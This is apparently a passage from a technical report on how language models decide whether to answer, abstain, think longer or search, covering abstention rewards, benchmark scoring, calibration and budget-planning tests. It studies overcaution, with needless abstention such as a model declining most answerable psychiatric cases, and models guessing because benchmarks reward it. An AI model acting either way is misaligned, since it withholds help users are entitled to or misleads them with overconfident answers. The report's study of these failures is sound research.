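With *W* = 0, the model almost never abstained, and it got about 82% of the puzzles right and 15% wrong. With *W* = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and wrong answers fell below 2%. Right answers also fell, to 77.5%, so the model lost roughly one right answer for every three wrong ones it avoided.

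With *W* = 20, the model abstained on everything, possibly because models get many puzzles wrong early in training. A model that is right half the time scores −9.5 on average when it answers, so it can learn to abstain before it learns to solve the puzzles.

Many of the abstentions with *W* = 1 were needless. When the researchers asked the same model again each time it abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it could solve most of the puzzles it had declined. Those abstentions were computation failures, and the right response was to try again. Because every puzzle had a solution, the model could learn to recognize puzzles that were too hard for it but not puzzles that had no answer.

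Peng and colleagues trained models to give separate replies in those two cases, using the following rewards:

- 1 for solving a sound problem or for calling a contradictory one unsolvable
- 0 for a wrong solution
- −0.5 for calling a sound problem unsolvable
- *k*(*τ* − *β*) for saying that a problem is beyond the model's capabilities

Here *β* is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that are correct, *τ* is a target that rises during training, and *k* is a constant. If *τ* is 0.6, admitting defeat earns 0.35*k* on a problem the model solves 25% of the time, but loses 0.3*k* on one it solves 90% of the time.

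The training set had 637 problems, of which 289 were unsolvable. After training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved 69.4% of the solvable test problems, up from 43.4%, and flagged 87.5% of the unsolvable ones, up from 38.8%. But most of the test problems were the same kinds of puzzle as the training problems. On competition mathematics, the model flagged only 40.4% of the contradictory problems, up from 14.8%.

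The unsolvable examples were essential. When Peng and colleagues left them out but kept the penalty for false alarms, a smaller model flagged just 4.2% of the unsolvable problems. When trained with both, the smaller model abstained less than one trained with an earlier method, TruthRL (10.6% compared with 18.6%), and was more accurate (45.5% compared with 39.0%). So this training teaches a model to distinguish problems that have no answer from problems that are hard for it, while limiting needless abstention. It doesn't teach the model to indicate whether a larger budget would help, since *β* measures success only within the training budget.

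### How often recent models abstain

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall in economically important fields. Its index is accuracy (the percentage of right answers) minus the percentage of wrong answers, so subtracting the index from accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. The table shows this percentage for three Claude models. The figures for the older two come from an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking. The Fable models ran with a second model as a fallback.

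| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 60% | 25% | 15% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Extra effort made little difference to Opus 5. In another Artificial Analysis ranking, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an index of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. These comparisons cover only the top settings, whereas Zhao and colleagues started from low effort and found that errors rose with effort in several older models.

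Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, because it made fewer mistakes, although its accuracy wasn't among the top three. It must therefore have got at most 66% of the questions right and at most about 12% wrong, and declined or got partly right at least 22%.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and the difference between the two was slightly smaller than Mythos 5's. *Honesty & Hallucinations* cites system card figures for an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which got 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions right and was unsure about 12.9%, leaving 27.0% wrong.

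Subtracting wrong answers from right ones rewards a model for answering whenever its confidence is above 50%, a threshold that is too low for many uses. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.1 would score 2 points per hundred questions on *AA-Omniscience*, barely more than a model that always abstained. Mythos Preview would score about −21 on its question set.

### What a good abstention tells the user

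"I don't know" is a poor reply to the questions about the schoolteacher, the multiplication and the train, because the user needs to do something different in each case.

For the schoolteacher, the model should say that it can't give a reliable date and suggest where to look, such as the local register of births. It should not add that nobody knows the date.

If the model runs out of budget on the multiplication, it can still report that the product is about 3.529 × 10^19 and ends in 88, that it hasn't worked out the digits in between, and that a calculator would give them at once. On a harder problem, it could list the cases it has finished and the approach it would try next. It shouldn't promise that more effort will help unless it has some reason to think so.

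In the train problem, the model can ask for the distance and also say that the trip takes an hour for every 80 kilometres. The user may then be able to finish the calculation without asking again.

A model often can't tell why it failed, so it is safer to report what happened than to diagnose the cause. "I couldn't recall this" is accurate whether the fact is missing or the model failed to recall it, whereas "this wasn't in my training data" may be false. "I found no solution" is better than "there is no solution" unless the model can prove that none exists.

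In *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, Sahoo (2026) trained a model to write more informative abstentions. Each one describes the missing knowledge, lists the concepts needed to answer, suggests a search query and states how sure the model is that it doesn't know. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak. The trained model nearly always used the right format, but its replies matched the reference concepts hardly better than before (0.0436 compared with 0.0421 on a scale from 0 to 1). The reward also didn't depend on whether the model could have answered the question, so the training could encourage needless abstention.

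### The case against frequent abstention

Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but can also withhold a right one. Mistral 3.1 abstained on 58% of the psychiatric cases that contained enough information, and a doctor who got no answer that often would probably stop using the model.

The harm from a wrong answer also depends on how easily the user can check it. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, and a penalty of 1 for homework help, which lowers the threshold to 50%. A fix with a 20% chance of working may be worth suggesting to a programmer who can test it in seconds. A tentative answer with an honest confidence estimate often helps such users more than no answer, since they can apply their own threshold.

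Declining to give an answer also has different consequences from declining to try. OpenAI's unreleased model fully solved only about 6% of the open problems it attempted, but it might have missed many of its roughly 230 full solutions if it had skipped every problem it expected to fail. Where a program can check a proof, a failed attempt wastes computation but doesn't mislead anyone. A model can then reasonably try problems it will probably fail, provided it doesn't present the failures as solutions.

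## How to test whether a model chooses well

Most benchmarks, like the simplest training reward, give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so they can't show whether a model abstains wisely. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under this grading, whatever the model believes. So if two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure will score higher than the one that abstains.

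Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine of them, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, grade replies as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but even there an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, makes the same criticism of four other benchmarks. On two of them, MMLU and HellaSwag, every question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing and zero by abstaining.

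Tests such as *AA-Omniscience* penalize wrong answers. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few special tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing, so they want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Their proposal is to add a confidence target to each question. The instructions state the break-even confidence *t* and the matching penalty for a mistake, *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*. (For a target of 0.75 the paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

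Exams for people often penalise wrong answers, as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT do, and their instructions explain the penalty. Without that information, a model has no basis for deciding whether to give an answer it is 60% sure of, so it will fall back on a default. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained about half the time at 77% confidence when given no threshold. That default is too cautious if a mistake loses 1 point and too bold if it loses 9. A hidden penalty therefore favours whichever model's default happens to suit it. If the test states the penalty, the same model can do best at every penalty level.

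A model is behaviourally calibrated if, at every target, it answers the questions on which its chance of being right is above the target and abstains on the others. Testers can check this from the replies alone, without asking for a confidence figure. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions at a target of 0.5, but only 50 of those 80 at 0.75. It should be right on more than three quarters of the 50. Of its earlier answers to the 30 questions it dropped, 50 to 75% should have been right, or about 15 to 22. If 28 were right, the model abstained too often at 0.75. If only five were right, it shouldn't have answered those questions at 0.5 either.

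### Whether models follow a stated target

The evidence is mixed. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) report in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more when the prompt explained the scoring. But Moon (2026) describes a less favorable case study by Kalai and colleagues in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, yet at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a model that always abstains.

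Abstention can also rise for reasons unrelated to the target. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on questions with short factual answers. With a stated target of 0.75, they abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added one line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention jumped to 91%. The models still did not follow the scoring rule, which calls for more abstention at a higher target. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by just −0.8 percentage points with the line and by −5.5 points without it.

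The models' poor estimates of their own chances don't fully explain this. In another experiment, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked them to give it or abstain. They only had to compare two numbers, and they still barely responded to the target. These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones may do better.

How often a model abstains also depends on the questions. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models 1,273 medical questions under five penalties for mistakes, and none of the models ever abstained. On GPQA, where the models made more mistakes, GPT-4o abstained on up to 21% of the questions when a mistake lost 100 points.

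Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) separated bad estimates from bad decisions. They had ten models answer or abstain under penalties from 0.1 to 100 points and also state their confidence. They then calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program had applied the break-even rule to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the program improved every model's score. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from −0.78 to −0.46.

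Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The gains from the program support this, but all ten scores stayed below zero, so every model would still have done better by never answering. On these questions, the models both failed to use the information they had and were far too confident. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 85% and had a calibration error of 73 points.

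### Penalties at different thinking budgets

None of these tests varied how long the model could think. Jurayj and colleagues added penalties to their budget-forcing experiment, in which two models with 32 billion weights, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, thought for between 500 and 8,000 tokens on each of the 30 AIME24 problems. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The answer counted only if this probability was above a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95, and otherwise the model abstained. They proposed three ways of scoring the results.

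| Setting | Points lost for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exam odds | 0 | 0% |
| Jeopardy odds, after the quiz show | 1 | 50% |
| High-stakes odds | 20 | about 95% |

At exam odds, the best threshold is 0, and the two models improved at about the same rate as their budgets grew. At Jeopardy odds, both did much better with a threshold of 0.95 than when they answered everything, and R1 was well ahead of s1 at the larger budgets. The models solved the problems about equally well, so R1's advantage must have come from confidence that better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This advantage would not have appeared on a leaderboard that reported only accuracy.

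Thirty problems are enough to show that such a difference can exist, but too few to measure it well. At high-stakes odds, one wrong answer cancels 20 right ones, or two thirds of the set.

#### Why selective accuracy can fall as a model improves

At the higher thresholds, selective accuracy sometimes fell as the token budget grew. Suppose a model with a threshold of 0.95 answers the four easiest problems after 1,000 tokens and gets them all right. After 8,000 tokens, it answers 15 and gets 13 right. Its selective accuracy has dropped from 100% to 87%, although it may still be right about the first four. The extra thinking raised its confidence above the threshold on harder problems, where it is less reliable.

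Longer thinking raises the model's score from 4 to 11 at Jeopardy odds but lowers it from 4 to −27 at high-stakes odds, where the two mistakes lose 40 points. Selective accuracy alone can't show whether longer thinking improves the score or lowers it.

To see whether more thinking also turns right answers wrong, testers have to track the same problems across budgets. Jurayj and colleagues did this for R1 and found that its average confidence in right answers rose with the budget, even as the number of right answers grew.

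### What changes when thinking has a price

Jurayj and colleagues did not penalize computation in their scores, so an answer after 8,000 tokens earned as much as the same answer after 500. They acknowledge this and warn that such scoring could encourage higher energy use. *You Only Think Once* (2026) instead subtracts a fixed penalty for every token from the expected accuracy.

Invented results for four models on the same 100 questions illustrate the effect. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and thinking longer about a question loses 0.2.

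| Model | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score if thinking is free | Price of longer thinking | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | **20** |
| B | 60 | 55 | 5 | 50 | 0 | **50** |
| C | 80 | 72 | 8 | 64 | 20 | **44** |
| D | 80 | 72 | 8 | 64 | 8 | **56** |

Model A answers all 100 questions without thinking for long. Model B answers the 60 questions it is confident about and declines the other 40. Model C thinks longer about all 100. Model D thinks longer only about the 40 that B declined, and gets the same results as C.

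A has higher accuracy than B, although it makes eight times as many mistakes. B has the highest selective accuracy, at 92%, but that measure doesn't count the 17 right answers B could have added by thinking longer. C and D tie if there is no penalty for thinking. Only the final score shows that D made the best choices and that C would have done better by making the same choices as B.

The ranking depends on the penalties for wrong answers and longer thinking. Longer thinking adds 14 points to B's score, so D beats B only if the penalty for longer thinking is less than 0.35 points per question, and C beats B only if it is less than 0.14. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, B and D would tie at 40. A useful report would therefore give the numbers of right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and tokens, so that readers can apply their own penalties.

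We can also calculate how far D is from perfect. Suppose B's 60 answers stay as they are, and an oracle knows which of the other 40 questions longer thinking will solve. The oracle would think longer about those 17 and decline the other 23 at once, scoring 72 − 5 − 17 × 0.2 = 63.6. D's regret is the difference between this score and its own, which is 7.6 points. D lost 4.6 points by thinking longer about the 23 questions it couldn't solve and 3 more by answering three of them wrongly.

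### Planning how to spend a shared budget

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, used an oracle of this kind to test whether models can plan their own computation. They tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended thinking, which made 30 configurations. The problems came from AIME, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Each test ran as follows:

1. The model attempts every problem once, in separate sessions. The researchers record whether it was right and how many tokens it used.
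2. The model then sees about 30 of the problems together, without those records, and a total budget. In the main test this is half of the tokens that its first attempts used.
3. It returns a plan that lists which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each one.
4. The researchers work out from the records how many problems the plan would have solved.

They scored each plan in two ways. Advisory scoring doesn't use the plan's token allocations. For each problem, it deducts the number of tokens the model used on its first attempt, and it stops at the first problem that no longer fits the budget. Enforced scoring counts a problem as solved only if the model got it right on the first attempt and the plan allocated at least as many tokens as that attempt used. It deducts the full allocation whether or not the problem counts as solved.

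The main measure is

efficiency = (*V* − *V*ᵣ) / (*V*ₒ − *V*ᵣ)

Here *V* is the number of problems the plan solves, *V*ᵣ is the average for 1,000 random orders, and *V*ₒ is the number solved by an oracle with access to all the records. The oracle attempts only the problems that the model solved, starting with those that needed the least computation. If the oracle solves 12 and random orders average six, a plan that solves nine has an efficiency of 0.5 and a plan that solves three has −0.5. The researchers also report regret as a share of the oracle's total, which is 25% for the first plan and 75% for the second.

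#### How well the models planned

With advisory scoring, average efficiency was 0.10, so the plans were only slightly better than random orders, and they missed 50% of what the oracle achieved. With enforced scoring, average efficiency was −0.60 and the plans missed 88%. No configuration was best on all four sets of problems. Extended thinking generally raised accuracy but did not consistently improve the plans.

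The −0.60 doesn't mean that the models chose problems worse than chance, because the random orders always use advisory scoring and so never lose points for a bad token forecast. A fairer comparison keeps each model's chosen problems and their order but splits the budget equally among those problems. On one set of plans, this raised enforced efficiency from −0.57 to −0.13, so the models' token forecasts were worse than no forecast. The models gave 80% of the chosen problems fewer tokens than the first attempt had used, typically about a quarter as many. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta used only problems that the model had solved before, enforced efficiency was still negative for 66 of 71 sets, so the low scores were not just due to problems the models couldn't solve.

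Enforced scoring may be too harsh, since a model told it has fewer tokens could write a shorter solution. The researchers told three models their own allocations and had them solve the problems again. Accuracy rose (from 8.8% to 17.1% for GLM 5.1), but the models stayed within their allocations only 6 to 37% of the time. The oracle's score also partly reflects luck. When models attempted problems three times, the results agreed in only 83% of cases, so no planner could have predicted all the recorded results.

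In the advisory results, the plans left out 8% of the problems although the model had solved them, and spent tokens on another 25% although it had failed them. So the models wasted effort about three times as often as they skipped a problem they could have solved. But a wrong answer in *TRIAGE* loses only the tokens spent on it, so the results don't show how the models would plan if mistakes were harmful.

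#### Unanswerable questions in the plan

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also replaced between a quarter and all of the science problems with unanswerable ones from *AbstentionBench*. A good plan would leave these out. Models left out between 0% and 76% of them, and six of the 30 configurations left out fewer than 10%. On average, 51% of the planned tokens went to unanswerable problems, only a little better than the 62.5% that would have gone to them under an even split over every problem.

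A model could also leave out unanswerable problems by leaving out nearly everything. The researchers therefore calculated

discrimination = share of unanswerable problems left out + share of answerable problems included − 1

Discrimination is zero for a model that includes every problem, for one that includes none and, on average, for one that picks at random. Without extended thinking, one Qwen 3.5 model left out 76% of the unanswerable problems, the highest share, but its discrimination was only 0.20 because it also left out many answerable ones.

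In *TRIAGE*, extended thinking raised discrimination in all ten models tested with and without it, from an average of 0.14 to 0.45. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that thinking models abstained less on flawed questions. The results may differ because the models are different, and also because a model in *TRIAGE* only has to decide whether a question is worth attempting, before it starts to work towards an answer.

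### Sorting questions by why the answer is unavailable

*TRIAGE* distinguishes unanswerable problems from the rest, but it doesn't distinguish missing facts from computation failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) built a test of 3,000 questions, divided into four equal groups by the reason a model shouldn't be able to answer them. For each group, the table adds the kind of failure and the best response in this report's terms.

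| Why the answer is unavailable | Kind of failure | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The person, place or idea in the question is invented | Unanswerable question | Point out that it doesn't seem to exist |
| The event happened after the model's training | Missing fact | Search |
| The fact is true but very obscure | Missing fact or recall failure | Think briefly, then search |
| Someone has blacked out the answer in a document | Unanswerable from the document | Report that the document doesn't give it |

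Each model's overall score combines how often it abstained or hedged (30%), how often it avoided a flat false statement (45%) and how well calibrated its flat answers were (25%). Scores for the 14 models ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

Models that did well on invented subjects also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95. Scores on the blacked-out documents had almost no correlation with scores on the other three groups. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, came tenth on invented subjects and first on documents. Only 14 models were tested, so the true correlation could be moderate, but a developer who wants a model to notice gaps in documents should test that directly.

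The document questions also had a good control. Şenol and colleagues restored the missing value and asked again. In 95.8% of the pairs, the models abstained or hedged when the value was missing and answered correctly when it was there, so they weren't just refusing to answer questions about documents. The other three groups had no such control, so a model that abstained on every question in them would get full marks on the first two parts of the score.

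The software that labelled the replies was less reliable. In a sample of 560 replies that people also labelled, it underestimated the share of abstentions and hedges by an average of about 14 percentage points.

More importantly for deciding when to think, none of the four groups contains computation failures, and the researchers switched off thinking and tools. So the test can show whether a model abstains when it should, but not whether it would have thought longer about the ten-digit product or searched for the birthday.

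### What a sound test would need

A test of whether a model chooses well needs to penalize mistakes as Jurayj and colleagues did, limit computation as Al Nazi and Roy Dipta did, and sort questions by cause as Şenol and colleagues did. Each of their tests did only one of the three.

To know why a model fails a question, testers could invent facts for fictional biographies that it has never seen, choose facts that it can complete in a familiar passage but not recall when asked, and generate calculations of any length. Each unanswerable question should also have an answerable version, such as the train question with the distance included. Otherwise a model could do well by recognising the style of the unanswerable ones.

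Testers should run every question many times under each option the model may choose, such as 50 tokens, 20,000 tokens or a search engine, to find which option suits each question. It's best to use separate attempts to identify the best option and to score the model, so that one lucky success with an option the model didn't choose doesn't count as a missed opportunity.

Testers should tell the model the penalty for a mistake, for a thousand tokens and for a search. They should then change these penalties and check whether the model's choices change in the right direction. Moon's results show that measuring the abstention rate at a single penalty isn't enough.

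High penalties also require an accurate answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions. Suppose a test marked that share of right answers as wrong and gave one point for each answer marked right. A model that answered all 100 questions correctly would then score about 35 points if each answer marked wrong lost 9 points, and about −36 if each lost 20.

**Comparison with simple policies.** Suppose a test contains equal numbers of the three kinds of question from the start of this report. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 3, longer thinking subtracts 0.1 and a search subtracts 0.2. An immediate answer is always wrong. Longer thinking solves 90% of the products, a search finds 80% of the birthdays, and the model abstains if it still has no good answer. The expected scores are as follows.

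| Question | Answer at once | Think longer | Search | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteacher's birthday | −3.0 | −0.1 | **0.6** | 0 |
| Ten-digit product | −3.0 | **0.8** | −0.2 | 0 |
| Train with no distance | −3.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | **0** |

The best choice for each question gives an average of 0.47. Choosing at random among the last three options gives 0.09, and always thinking longer gives 0.20. A model could therefore score 0.20, well above random choice, without being able to tell the questions apart. An evaluation should compare the model's score with that of the best fixed policy as well as with that of random choice.

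The mix of questions matters for the same reason. If 90% of them were products and the rest were split equally between the other two kinds, a model that always thought longer would score 0.71 and one that chose perfectly would score 0.75, so the test could hardly detect good judgement.

**A test should count the two errors separately.** A model gives up too early if it abstains when a permitted option would have been worthwhile, and it persists in vain if it keeps thinking when no permitted amount of thinking would be worthwhile. With the point values above, a model that gave up on ten products would lose 8 points, and so would one that thought in vain about 80 trains. The first model needs to persist more and the second less, but their total scores wouldn't show this.

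The first count should be divided by the number of questions where continuing was worthwhile, and the second by the number where it wasn't. Otherwise, both would depend on the mix of questions. *StopLoss* (2026), a system that stops AI agents when they seem likely to fail, already limits the first share. Its developers set the stopping threshold on past runs so that it would have stopped at most a chosen share of the successful ones. Even a threshold that never stopped anything would meet that limit, so they would also need to report the share of failing runs it stops.
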